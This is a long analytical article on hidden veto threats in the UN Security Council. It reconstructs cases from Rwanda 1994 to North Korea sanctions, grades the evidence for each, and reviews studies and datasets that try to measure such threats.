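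Elected members may also not know why the permanent members dropped a proposal. If they did not hear what the permanent members said to each other, they can often only infer the reason. In an interview published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026), Shamala Kandiah Thompson, the head of Security Council Report, said that some of the states that founded the organisation had felt short of information during their Council terms. Its first director, Colin Keating, had been on the Council during the 1994 Rwandan genocide, and the experience shaped his view of what members needed to know.

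Even an ambassador who threatens a veto may not know whether the government would carry it out, since most ambassadors check with their capitals before a vote. An ambassador who tells the penholder that a paragraph "will be difficult for my capital" may be threatening a veto, asking for time or reporting a real disagreement at home. The penholder may hear a threat that the ambassador can later honestly deny making.

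Security Council Report notes that there is often anecdotal evidence of explicit veto threats, but that implicit threats are harder to establish. Testimony is the only direct evidence of implicit threats, because published documents show at most their effects. Testimony is most convincing when opposing sides give the same account, or when a member admits to blocking something, as Russia did in March 2026 over the Council's programme of work.

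Recent testimony rarely meets this standard. Security Council Report interviewed diplomats in April and May 2026 for its study of penholders that year, but usually does not name them. The study describes, for example, how a country that joined the Council in 2021 asked the United Kingdom to share the pen on Libya and learned that an earlier arrangement with Germany had been an exception. It does not identify the country, so outsiders cannot ask whether that country then gave up on proposals of its own.

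## Five cases reconstructed from documents and reporting

An account of a veto threat is more convincing when documents support it. Security Council Report has proposed that a think tank or university keep a systematic record of such threats. For each one, researchers would ask whether anyone wrote a draft, what it contained, which permanent member threatened to veto it, and how, for example in a closed meeting or a private conversation.

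The answers can show that a permanent member objected, but not that the draft would have passed without the objection. In the five cases below, the evidence of an objection is usually much stronger than the evidence of its effect.

### Rwanda, 1994: the size of the UN force

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were already in the country, helping to carry out a peace agreement between the government and a Tutsi-led rebel movement. Nahory writes that the Council failed to act because of hidden vetoes by France and the United States. Security Council Report also names Rwanda as a case where explicit or implicit veto threats prevented meaningful action.

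The records on Rwanda are unusually good. An independent United Nations inquiry, whose members included former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, searched the organisation's archives in 1999. *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs, 2014) describes nearly 300 diplomatic cables released after declassification requests in four countries. Diplomats reported on the closed consultations to their capitals, so researchers can compare several accounts of the same meeting.

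Some of the weakening happened before the Council had a draft. In August 1993 a UN team visited Rwanda to plan the force and estimated that it would need 4,500 troops. The United States suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. UN officials believed that the Council would not approve 4,500, and the inquiry thought they were probably right. The Secretary-General therefore asked for 2,548. The United States then proposed amendments that weakened the force's mandate, including its role in disarming civilians.

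The killing began after attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane on 6 April 1994. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day. Belgium decided to bring its troops home and lobbied Council members to withdraw the whole force.

On 13 April Nigeria presented a draft resolution for the Council's non-aligned members, a group of developing countries. The full text, which the US mission sent to Washington, appears in the National Security Archive's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), a collection of declassified cables. The draft's fifth paragraph would have enlarged the force and given it a mandate to help restore law and order. According to the US cable, Brazil, Djibouti and Nigeria wanted the peacekeepers to protect civilians. Several other members thought this nearly impossible, even with far more troops and weapons.

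The next day a working group negotiated the rest of the draft and set the fifth paragraph aside. New Zealand, as Council president, then worked with France and Nigeria on a substitute, which US diplomats said "they hoped would meet American concerns". The substitute gave the warring sides five days to agree to a ceasefire and put off any decision about the force. Members were rewriting the text for the United States before it announced its final position. France's part in this does not fit Nahory's account well. That day France preferred to keep the force in Rwanda without the Belgians.

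On 15 April the State Department told its diplomats to "oppose any effort at this time to preserve a UNAMIR presence in Rwanda" (Ferroggiaro, 2001, *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*). UNAMIR was the UN force there. The department added that withdrawing it did not require a Council resolution. Ferroggiaro observes that such a resolution would probably have attracted criticism.

The US delegation said in the closed consultations that day that if the Council had to decide at once, it would accept only a withdrawal. It later indicated it could also accept a very small remaining force, as Russia and the United Kingdom proposed. British, Czech, New Zealand and UN records all describe the American call for withdrawal, so the evidence of this objection does not depend on the US government. The State Department was still redacting the call from its own cable 22 years later, according to the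 National Security Archive's *22 Years Later US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016).

On 21 April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 912, which cut the force to about 270. Negotiators kept the non-aligned draft's description of the killing but reversed its proposal on troops. In both texts, the Council is "appalled" at large-scale violence that had killed thousands of civilians, "including women and children".

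The veto list has no entry for Rwanda. The United States clearly opposed a larger force, but none of these documents shows an American diplomat threatening a veto. A larger force may also have lacked the nine votes it needed. At the UN Security Council's public *3368th meeting* (1994), Nigeria called a massive deployment under Chapter VII "not feasible" because no such force could be raised immediately. In private, Nigeria had said that the non-aligned members preferred a stronger force but could not support it because the political will was lacking. The British ambassador, David Hannay, had argued a week earlier that protecting civilians was "simply not achievable" with the UN's resources. Argentina's ambassador told US diplomats that the force should leave.

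A veto also cannot explain the cut. The force's mandate ran until 29 July, so the United States could have vetoed an enlargement but could not have used its veto to force a reduction. Reducing the force by resolution required nine votes, and any seven members could have prevented that by abstaining. They may have seen little point, because Belgium had left, Bangladesh was wavering and the force might have fallen apart anyway.

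The Council changed course in May. The United States proposed amending the new draft to require the warring parties' consent and delay most of the deployment. France and New Zealand resisted the delay. After hours of talks the Council authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May, but by 25 July only about 550 were in Rwanda. Authorising a larger force in April might therefore have achieved little by itself. However, France quickly found thousands of soldiers for its own operation in June, which suggests that governments could supply troops when they wanted to.

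American influence also went beyond the veto. In mid-May the State Department told its diplomats that the United States was not prepared to fly heavy equipment and troops into Kigali, the capital. A Council majority could not have forced it to.

According to Nahory, the UN inquiry admitted that the Council's failure to act "led directly to the genocide". But the inquiry criticised the Secretary-General, UN officials, the force's commanders and the many governments that would not send troops, as well as the Council. A hidden American veto was probably one cause of the Council's failure, but these records do not show that it was the decisive one.

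### Rwanda, 1994: the word "genocide"

Nahory also writes that the Council "could not even pass a resolution containing the word 'genocide'". This is wrong except for the first two months of the killing. Resolution 925, adopted on 8 June while the killing continued, notes reports that "acts of genocide have occurred in Rwanda", as the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1994) shows. Resolution 935, of 1 July, asked for an investigation that would cover possible acts of genocide.

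In late April the Czech Republic, an elected member, drafted a presidential statement that blamed Rwanda's government for genocide. US diplomats reported that China, Djibouti and France opposed a statement and did not want to accuse the government. Presidential statements need every Council member's agreement, so Rwanda, which had joined as an elected member that January, could block one.

The Americans noted that Rwanda and France would find a resolution harder to stop. Rwanda would have to vote against it or abstain, which would expose its isolation, and France "would likely be shamed into voting in favor", so diplomats who knew the negotiations well doubted that France would use its veto.

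Members eventually agreed on a statement that nearly quoted the Genocide Convention's definition but left out the word "genocide". Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador and the Council's president, wrote on the draft that "Rwanda/NAM [the Non-Aligned Movement] wouldn't allow the term genocide". Hannay likewise reported that Rwanda's ambassador had persuaded other non-aligned members to oppose the term. In this case, according to both ambassadors, elected members removed the word by withholding consensus.

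China, a permanent member, helped soften Resolution 925. The United States had presented a draft that used "genocide" on its own, but China objected in consultations and the sponsors settled for "acts of genocide". The notes that the inquiry cites do not mention a veto threat, and China might have abstained rather than vetoed the draft. The United States also gave up little, because Secretary of State Warren Christopher had approved the same phrase for American officials on 21 May.

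According to Nahory, the word "genocide" would have obliged the convention's parties to intervene. American officials disagreed about this. A Pentagon paper of 1 May warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something", but the State Department officials who advised Christopher three weeks later found no such legal obligation. The inquiry said that the convention mainly requires states to pass laws against genocide, but that Council members arguably had a moral duty to respond.

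Rwanda had no veto, but its seat on the Council gave it influence. In May the Council voted separately on the part of Resolution 918 that imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda, and the embargo passed despite Rwanda's vote against it. But Rwanda's ambassador also sat in the closed consultations and reported to the government that was organising the killing. According to Ferroggiaro, the government's ministers knew by the weekend of 16 April that the Council was in retreat, and decided to extend the massacres to the rest of the country. UN officials later told the inquiry that the ambassador's presence had limited what they felt able to tell the Council.

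### Iraq, March 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. On 24 February 2003 Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States presented a draft declaring that Iraq had failed to take it. Their revised draft of 7 March gave Iraq ten more days to cooperate fully, after which the sponsors intended to go to war.

On 5 March the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Russia declared that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. Five days later President Jacques Chirac said on television that France would vote no "whatever the circumstances", and Russia's foreign minister also promised a no vote. British ministers took Chirac to mean that France would veto any ultimatum. French officials replied that he had been describing the French position as it stood that evening.

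The sponsors had only one other firm supporter, Bulgaria. China, France, Germany, Russia and Syria opposed the draft. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan had not committed, and the sponsors needed five of the six. On 14 March Chile suggested giving Iraq about three more weeks, but the United States refused.

On 17 March the sponsors announced that they would not ask for a vote. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, blamed the country that had threatened to veto any ultimatum. The French ambassador replied that most of the Council opposed the draft. Chirac had predicted on television that the draft would fall short of nine votes, in which case a French "no" would not be a veto.

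In 2016, a British public inquiry under John Chilcot supported the French side of this dispute, concluding that by 12 March 2003 there was no chance of a majority for the draft before the United States took military action. The war began on 20 March, and the veto list has no entry for the draft.

However, the French threat may have lost the sponsors votes. A government that risked anger at home by supporting the war had less reason to do so if France was going to block the resolution anyway. Nahory makes the related argument that France spoke publicly because it expected worldwide support to help other members resist American pressure. Some of the six might have voted yes if France had promised to abstain, but it is doubtful that five would have.

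Greenstock's explanation also served a British interest. Prime Minister Tony Blair had said in February that Britain might act despite a veto it considered unreasonable. Britain could defend the war more easily if one permanent member had obstructed it than if most of the Council did not support it. Sponsors may therefore exaggerate the role of a veto threat, even when a president has made the threat on television.

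### Syria, April 2017

On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town under opposition control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States drafted a resolution that would have condemned the attack and required Syria to give investigators flight logs, the names of helicopter squadron commanders and access to air bases. Russia, Syria's ally, wrote a rival draft without these demands.

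The ten elected members circulated a third draft on 6 April as a compromise. It reportedly kept the condemnation and the demand for cooperation, but was less specific about what Syria had to hand over. That evening the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

On 12 April the Council voted on the text by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It won ten votes, but Russia vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against it, while China, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. The elected members' draft never came to a vote.

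The veto list therefore has one entry for these negotiations, although members wrote three drafts. According to Security Council Report, Russia vetoed all 18 blocked drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten. The April 2017 draft is one of the eight that Russia vetoed without China.

Russia's record does not establish that it also stopped the elected members' text. Russia had shown that it would resist attempts to hold Syria's government responsible, and later that year it vetoed renewing the body investigating who had used chemical weapons in Syria. But in 2015 it had voted to create that body, in a resolution that required all parties in Syria to cooperate with it. Russia might have accepted similar general language again, or at least abstained.

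The missile strike made a compromise harder for everyone. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also pressed their own, more demanding text, and they may have preferred a public Russian veto to a resolution that asked less of Syria. Any of these explanations could account for why the elected members' draft never went to a vote. Choosing between them would require knowing what Russia told those members about their draft, and there is no reliable public account of that.

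### Climate and security, 2020–2021

Germany, an elected member in 2019 and 2020, wanted the Council to adopt a resolution on how climate change can worsen conflicts. In June 2020 it launched a public initiative with nine other Council members. Its draft reportedly proposed a UN special envoy for climate and security. Germany led a Council debate on the subject in July, during its presidency, but did not put the draft to a vote.

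According to press reports, Germany shelved the text because the United States, under President Donald Trump, threatened to veto it. The threat was private and is known mainly from diplomats' remarks to journalists. Ten members had backed the initiative, so the draft may well have had the nine votes it needed. In this respect the case for a hidden veto is stronger than it was over Iraq, although the threat itself is much less well documented.

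The American position changed when Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Ireland and Niger, both elected members, then led work on a new draft, which more than 100 countries co-sponsored. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and to report on them within two years. Twelve members, including the United States, voted for it on 13 December 2021. Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained.

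Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India said that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country takes part.

Members blocked two drafts on the same subject, but the veto list includes only the second. Someone who relied on the list would conclude that Russia alone had blocked a draft.

The 2021 vote raises the possibility that Russia may also have been willing to veto the German draft in 2020. If so, that draft would have failed even without American opposition. Russia did not need to state its position, because the United States was already blocking the draft. One member's hidden veto can conceal another's, and in that case neither alone decides the outcome. Russia might also have abstained in 2020, when its relations with Germany were better.

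### North Korea, 2006–2024

The sanctions on North Korea are the main evidence that permanent members can bargain under the threat of a veto and still agree on enforcement. The Council unanimously adopted a series of sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, although China, North Korea's neighbour and ally, could have vetoed each one.

The first talks followed missile launches in July 2006. Japan, then an elected member, drafted sanctions under Chapter VII. China made clear that it would veto the draft. The Council then adopted a weaker resolution that did not mention Chapter VII.

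North Korea's first nuclear test, that October, led China to accept binding sanctions. But China and Russia wanted to make sure that nobody could use the resolution to justify an attack, so the text cited Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of armed force. The sponsors also softened the provisions on inspecting North Korean cargo.

The Council imposed new sanctions after each of the six nuclear tests.

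| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days after the test | Main measures added |
|---|---|---:|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons-related goods and luxury goods |
| May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Ban on nearly all North Korean arms exports; panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
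| September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Annual cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Cap on refined oil imports; ban on textile exports |

The United States and China usually negotiated first and showed the other members a draft when they were close to agreement. The long delays in 2016 reflect how hard it could be for them to agree. China accepted limits on North Korean coal that March, but the resolution exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", meaning trade that supported ordinary North Koreans. China kept buying large amounts of the coal, and in November the Council replaced the exemption with a cap.

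An early US draft obtained by journalists is good evidence of what the United States gave up in September 2017. It called for a complete oil embargo, a freeze on the assets of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and authority to use force when inspecting ships. None of these provisions survived. China and Russia had publicly opposed measures that might cause North Korea to collapse, and President Vladimir Putin had warned that cutting off the country's oil would harm ordinary people.

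The United States may have made some of its demands in order to trade them away, as with the clause on force in the first Libya draft of 2011. Even so, China and Russia almost certainly made the sanctions weaker than the United States wanted. None of these negotiations appears on the veto list.

China had its own reasons to agree. It wanted neither a nuclear-armed North Korea nor a war on its border. The United States was also threatening military action and had begun to penalise Chinese companies that traded with North Korea. By the logic of Voeten's model, in which a superpower gains from being able to act alone, China could use a Council resolution to keep some control over the American response.

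The sanctions were enforcement in the sense that they bound every UN member and cut off much of North Korea's legal trade. But they did not stop its weapons programme, and they were upheld only while the permanent members supported them.

In December 2017 the Council lowered the cap on oil supplies to North Korea and promised to restrict them further if the country launched another long-range missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and the United States drafted a resolution to lower the cap again. On 26 May, 13 members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, even though both had voted for the 2017 commitment.

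By then they wanted to ease the sanctions. In December 2019 they had circulated a draft that would have lifted the bans on textile and seafood exports, among others, but they never put it to a vote. The United States opposed the draft and could have vetoed it. But the draft probably lacked the nine votes it needed to pass, so it is a weak example of a hidden American veto.

The sanctions had no expiry date, but the Council had to renew the panel of experts each year. In March 2024 the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia wanted the sanctions to have an end date. When it did not get one, it vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

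The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force. In October 2024, 11 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The team could publish findings but lacked the panel's mandate from the Council.

### Grading the evidence

The fourth column of the table below grades the evidence that a permanent member objected, and the last column grades the evidence that the veto, or the expectation of one, decided the result.

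| Case | Outcome | Vetoes on the list | Evidence of an objection | Evidence that the veto decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, larger force, April 1994 | Weakened and adopted | None | Strong: US instructions and other governments' records | Weak: no clear majority and few troops on offer |
| Rwanda, "genocide" in Resolution 925 | Weakened and adopted | None | Good: UN notes on China's objection | Weak: no recorded veto threat |
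| Iraq, March 2003 | Shelved | None | Very strong: public French and Russian statements | Weak: sponsors probably lacked nine votes |
| Syria, elected members' draft, 2017 | Shelved | None | Weak: no reliable account of Russia's response | Weak: several other explanations |
| Syria, draft by France, the UK and the US, 2017 | Vetoed | Russia | Conclusive | Conclusive: ten votes in favour |
| Climate, German draft, 2020 | Shelved | None | Moderate: press reports of a private US threat | Moderate: probably nine votes, but Russia might also have blocked it |
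| Climate, Irish–Nigerien draft, 2021 | Vetoed | Russia | Conclusive | Conclusive: 12 votes in favour |
| North Korea, sanctions, 2006–2017 | Weakened and adopted | None | Strong: public positions and a leaked draft | Good: though some US demands may have been tactical |
| North Korea, further sanctions, 2022 | Vetoed | China, Russia | Conclusive | Conclusive: 13 votes in favour |
| North Korea, panel of experts, 2024 | Vetoed | Russia | Conclusive | Conclusive: 13 votes in favour |

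## Attempts to measure hidden vetoes

Nobody knows how many hidden vetoes there have been. Nahory wrote in a footnote that they "must add up to many hundreds", but gave no method and said in the same sentence that counting them was impossible. Nahory also suggested the number of vetoes cast as a rough indicator, but the bargaining models show why it is a poor one.

Researchers have since built large datasets on the Council's meetings, resolutions and speeches. These do not record veto threats, so researchers look for possible signs of them, such as a war that the Council never discusses. Each of these signs can have other causes.

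### The missing drafts

Sponsors seldom make a draft official unless they expect it to pass, so most drafts stopped by a veto threat are missing from the archives that researchers use. *Sponsoring Resolutions on Civil Wars in the UN Security Council* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2018) points out that scholars have studied why the Council adopts or rejects resolutions but know little about why members introduce them.

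Suppose the Council adopts 40 resolutions in each of two years. In the first year, members considered 45 proposals and dropped five for lack of interest. In the second, they considered 80 and dropped 40 because a permanent member threatened a veto. A database of adopted resolutions would have 40 entries for each year. Adding vetoed drafts would not change either count, since nobody cast a veto in either year.

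Some datasets also omit failures that became public. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2025) covers every adopted resolution from 1946 to November 2025 but omits failed drafts. McKendree University's *Collective Security Dataset 1990-2020* describes 6,123 formal meetings using 122 variables, including the issue discussed and the votes taken. It lists private meetings because they have a meeting number, but they have no minutes to analyse. Closed consultations, where permanent members make most of their threats, are not formal meetings, so the dataset omits them.

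*Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* (Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby, 2022) addresses similar gaps in data on the Assembly. Earlier databases, they note, left out resolutions adopted by consensus and did not consistently cover failed drafts. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so their database cannot reveal hidden vetoes, but it could help with comparisons. If drafts on a subject regularly appeared in the Assembly but never in the Council, the veto would be one possible reason. Another would be that Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states, which makes them easier to propose and support.

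### Wars that the Council does not discuss

In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) studied how long civil wars take to reach the Council's agenda. Their data cover 276 episodes of fighting in 145 conflicts between 1990 and the start of 2017. They followed each episode from the time it began killing at least 25 people a year until the Council held a formal meeting about it, the fighting subsided or the study period ended.

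Just under 30% of the episodes reached the agenda. The average wait was a little over three years, but the Council took up some conflicts almost immediately and had still not discussed others after 27 years.

Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long something takes to happen. They estimated the hazard, here the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda will get there on a given day, and tested whether this chance was lower when Council members had ties to the country at war. For arms and trade, the figures below show the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much conflicts typically differ.

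| Tie to the country at war | Effect on the hazard if permanent members have it | Effect on the hazard if elected members have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | One ally: down 63%, but only after about six months; more than one: down about 70% | One or two allies: no clear effect; four or more: up 214% |
| Shared border or short sea crossing | Down 80% | Down 40% |
| Arms sales | Down 89% | No clear effect |
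| Trade, after one month | Down 78% | Down 89% |

An 80% lower hazard means that if a conflict had a 50% chance of reaching the agenda within a certain time, an otherwise identical conflict next to a permanent member would have about a 13% chance. Its chance of staying off the agenda would be 0.5 to the power of 0.2, or about 87%.

These results fit Nahory's claim that the Council avoids wars in which a permanent member has a stake. But the veto does not apply to decisions about the agenda, so it cannot have directly kept these wars off it. Members may have seen no point in discussing a war if they expected a permanent member to veto any resolution on it, which would amount to a hidden veto. They may also have feared losing aid or trade, or been persuaded that discussion would do harm. Binder and Golub acknowledge that they cannot even tell whether opponents persuaded a state not to ask for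 a meeting or persuaded the Council's president to leave the subject off the agenda.

The results for elected members are another reason for caution. Elected members have no veto, yet their trade with a country at war seems to delay discussion at least as much as permanent members' trade does. If the veto explained the delay, elected members' trade should have a much smaller effect. However, countries that trade heavily with one group tend to trade heavily with the other (the correlation is 0.88). Binder and Golub therefore had to estimate the two effects separately, so the figure for elected members may partly reflect permanent members' trade. The effect of bordering an elected member also became statistically uncertain in some of their additional tests.

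#### Different results from similar data

*Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg, 2022) covers the 84 countries that had an internal armed conflict between 1989 and 2019. The Council discussed 43 of them at formal meetings. Lundgren and Klamberg used 905 observations to estimate how likely a country was to appear on the agenda in a year when it had a conflict.

Unlike Binder and Golub, they examined each permanent member's interests separately. They found that France, the United Kingdom and the United States were less likely to involve the Council when their core interests were at stake, while China and Russia were more likely to do so. One explanation they offer is that the three Western members have more ways to act outside the Council. If so, one of them may keep a subject away from the Council without threatening anyone, because it prefers to handle it alone.

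The two studies also reach opposite conclusions about the effect of disagreement among members. Binder and Golub found that conflicts reached the agenda more slowly when the permanent members were further apart politically, although in most of their models this effect wore off within a few months. Lundgren and Klamberg found that conflicts were more likely to reach the agenda when members had divergent interests in them. They suggest that when interests vary widely, at least one member will probably care enough to ask for a meeting.

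The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Binder and Golub used General Assembly votes to estimate how far apart Council members were in general, and counted the days until the Council's first meeting on a conflict. Lundgren and Klamberg measured how much the permanent members differed in their alignment with the country at war, and checked whether the Council discussed the conflict at all in a given year. A divided Council could be slow to take up a conflict and then return to it year after year.

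The studies also disagree on which deaths matter. Binder and Golub found that civilian deaths sped up discussion but battle deaths did not. Lundgren and Klamberg found a clear effect for battle deaths over the whole period, but not for civilian deaths. This disagreement is serious because researchers need to account for a war's severity before they can say that the Council neglected it for political reasons.

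Frederking and Patane (2017), in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, counted meetings and resolutions on 40 conflicts from 1991 to 2013 and concluded that the evidence supported the Council's legitimacy. Binder and Golub report that the study found no significant effect of permanent members' trade or arms sales, but point out that its sample left out conflicts that never killed 1,000 people in a year. The sample may therefore miss smaller wars that a permanent member can more easily keep off the agenda.

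#### The case of Sri Lanka

Between 1989 and 2019, conflicts in Sudan appeared on the Council's agenda 244 times. Lundgren and Klamberg describe Sri Lanka's civil war as equally long and deadly, but the Council held no formal meetings on it.

Security Council Report lists Sri Lanka among the places where explicit or implicit veto threats prevented meaningful action. Binder and Golub mention it as a conflict that India, which has no veto, wanted to keep off the agenda. The absence of meetings is equally consistent with Indian pressure, a permanent member's opposition, or both. To classify Sri Lanka as a case of a hidden veto, a researcher would need evidence of what a permanent member said or what other members expected it to do.

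### Subjects that reach the agenda but lead to no decision

Agenda items that never lead to a resolution may be a better place to look for hidden vetoes, because at least one government wanted the Council to deal with them. Allen and Yuen (2020), in *Action or inaction*, collected data on the Council's activity from 1994 to 2013 to find out which issues it acted on and which it left on the agenda for years.

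But the Council's inaction on a subject can be harmless. Subjects are difficult to remove from the agenda, so some remain after the fighting has stopped or another organisation has taken over. Others stay because nobody has a workable proposal. To identify a hidden veto among these subjects, a researcher would again need to know what members wanted to propose.

Allen and Yuen (2022), in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, also argue that the Council's rules help less powerful members influence the content of resolutions. This makes it harder to measure hidden vetoes by how much a text changed during negotiations, because some changes will be concessions to elected members.

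Another approach is to look at what the Council creates when it does act. Andrew Lugg, a political scientist, and colleagues collected data covering 1972 to 2018 on the subsidiary bodies the Council sets up to carry out particular tasks. According to a summary by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, they found that the Council was more likely to create such bodies when the permanent members' preferences were aligned. The link was clearest for the strongest bodies, while alignment made less difference to weak and middling ones.

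This would be expected if permanent members used veto threats to prevent intrusive monitoring and let weaker arrangements pass. It would also be expected if permanent members wrote most of the proposals and suggested strong bodies only when they agreed on a goal, in which case there would be few blocked proposals to find. Under either explanation, a strong body is unlikely when the permanent members are divided, so the result is still useful for planning enforcement measures.

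### Who sponsors drafts

Sponsors put their names on a draft when they submit it, so researchers have a public record of who initiated it. *Introducing the UNSCRA dataset* (Knapp, 2025) records the sponsors of 2,179 drafts submitted between 1990 and 2023 and, from 2008 onwards, the members that led negotiations.

*Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council* (Helou and Hosli, 2026) analyses 875 drafts from 2009 to 2023. The sample includes drafts that failed but not those without a sponsor. The paper describes a shift around 2016 from joint sponsorship to permanent members acting alone. The table below groups its annual figures into two periods.

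| Council members sponsoring the draft | 2009–2015 | 2016–2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanent members only | 132 (35%) | 332 (67%) |
| Permanent and elected members together | 202 (53%) | 99 (20%) |
| Elected members only | 47 (12%) | 63 (13%) |
| All drafts | 381 | 494 |

The United Kingdom changed its practice the most. In 2014 it sponsored 46 drafts, all with other members. In 2023 it sponsored 20 drafts, including 18 on its own.

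Helou and Hosli conclude that permanent members dominate coalitions on the Council, "probably due to the effect of the 'hidden veto'". They did not test this explanation, because they recorded sponsors but not veto threats. The permanent members had a veto both before and after 2016, so its existence alone cannot explain the change. For the hidden veto to explain it, they would have had to use threats more often or more effectively after 2016.

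The figures for elected members make that explanation less likely. If growing veto threats had discouraged elected members from taking the initiative, they would probably have submitted fewer drafts of their own, but the share of such drafts stayed at about one in eight. The number of drafts that permanent and elected members sponsored together fell instead. Helou and Hosli also point to the penholder system, which seems a better explanation, since a penholder renewing a routine mandate may no longer see any benefit in adding co-sponsors.

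Sponsorship data also miss blocking that happens before a draft becomes official. If the United Kingdom removed a provision from an early text because China objected, the resulting draft would look the same in the dataset as one China had supported from the start.

#### Success rates

Knapp found that the Council adopts almost all P3 drafts that reach a vote, according to Helou and Hosli. Drafts that China or Russia co-sponsor are less likely to pass. Helou and Hosli report that all 21 drafts Russia submitted on its own between 2009 and 2023 failed, either because the United States vetoed them or because they did not get nine votes.

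Success rates partly depend on how carefully each member chooses what to put to a vote, so the P3's record does not show that they face little blocking. A penholder that drops or weakens every draft it expects to lose will have a perfect record, as the bargaining models predict for a sponsor that knows what the others will accept. Russia's poor record may reflect a willingness to force votes that it expects to lose.

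### Speeches and successive drafts

Researchers can now search most of what members have said in public. *The UN Security Council debates 1992-2023* contains 106,302 speeches, with the date and speaker of each. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) contains every available public transcript from 1946 to 2024, more than 87 million words.

Speeches can help show what a permanent member might have vetoed. Peez and Scherzinger (2025), in *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, compared permanent members' attitudes to sanctions over three decades and noted that there had been little systematic evidence on the subject. If a government began to criticise sanctions years before it vetoed any, other members may have started weakening their proposals in the meantime.

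A government may criticise a measure in public and then abstain, as China has often done. A government that wants to hide its opposition may say nothing. A government may also give more critical speeches because the Council is discussing different topics or because its speakers have a different audience in mind, even if what it would block hasn't changed.

Researchers might learn more by searching the transcripts for complaints made after a vote. Members sometimes say that they regret the loss of a provision, or explain that the sponsors changed a text to win their support. These remarks would give researchers a list of negotiations to investigate, though they would not show who had threatened a veto. The list would be biased towards negotiations involving members willing to complain in public.

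*Words of Power* contains every resolution from the first, in 1946, to Resolution 2722, in 2024, along with draft texts and meeting records. But comparing a resolution with its official draft will rarely reveal a hidden veto, because sponsors normally finish negotiating before they publish the draft. Researchers would need the zero draft, and ideally the text the penholder showed the other permanent members before that.

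*Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (2026), a study of states' influence on the Council from 1990 to 2019, begins with the problem that resolutions are compromises members negotiate behind closed doors. Any of the fifteen governments on the Council could supply the earlier drafts of a resolution. Every draft from 50 negotiations would be more useful for measuring hidden vetoes than another thousand final texts, because researchers could see which provisions disappeared and when, and then ask the negotiators why.

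Even a complete set of drafts would not by itself show whether a penholder deleted a paragraph because of a veto threat, to win elected members' votes, or as a planned concession.

### Holds in sanctions committees

Holds in sanctions committees are easier to count than veto threats. Every Council member sits on each committee, and the committees decide by consensus, so any member can suspend a decision by objecting, which is called placing a hold. Each hold applies to a particular request, such as one to approve a contract or appoint an expert, so someone with access to a committee's papers could list what each member held up and for how long.

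The Iraq sanctions committee handled many requests for humanitarian supplies under the Oil-for-Food programme. Nahory describes American and British blocking there, and notes that any of the fifteen members could in theory block decisions in sanctions committees, but only permanent members did so regularly.

If that is right, some of the influence in the Council that outsiders attribute to the veto may have other sources. Elected members had the same formal power as permanent members to object in the committee, yet seldom used it. Permanent members may have had more specialists to examine contracts, stronger interests in Iraq or less to fear from annoying others, and these advantages would also help them in Council negotiations. However, Nahory gives no figures, and the claim would need checking against the committee's records.

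A permanent member's objection in committee is also harder to overcome, because that member can veto a Council resolution that would settle the matter. An elected member has no veto, so the Council can override its hold with a resolution. Elected members may therefore have seen less point in placing holds.

The number of holds can mislead. Members place some holds to request more information and lift them within days, while others last for months. A count also gives a hold on a contract for spare parts the same weight as a hold on one for a power station, but if holds are totalled by value, a few expensive projects dominate. A fair comparison between countries would need the number of holds, their value, their length and the reasons members gave.

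Committees can also stall without anyone placing a hold on a request. In the dispute over the Iran sanctions, China and Russia object to the committee itself, not only to the choice of experts. By 25 May 2026, Council members had not agreed on who would chair any of the committees that year. A committee that barely functions has few decisions to hold up, so a fall in the number of holds could mean that blocking had become more effective.

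### A systematic record of veto threats

In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed a more direct approach, a record of veto threats. Researchers would stay in regular contact with Council members to learn when a permanent member made a threat. They would record the draft concerned, the member responsible and how it conveyed the threat. If the draft was unwritten, they would also record what it was meant to contain, and if the threat was only implicit, exactly what the member communicated. Where sources disagreed about whether anyone had made a threat, the researchers would explain the disagreement case by case.

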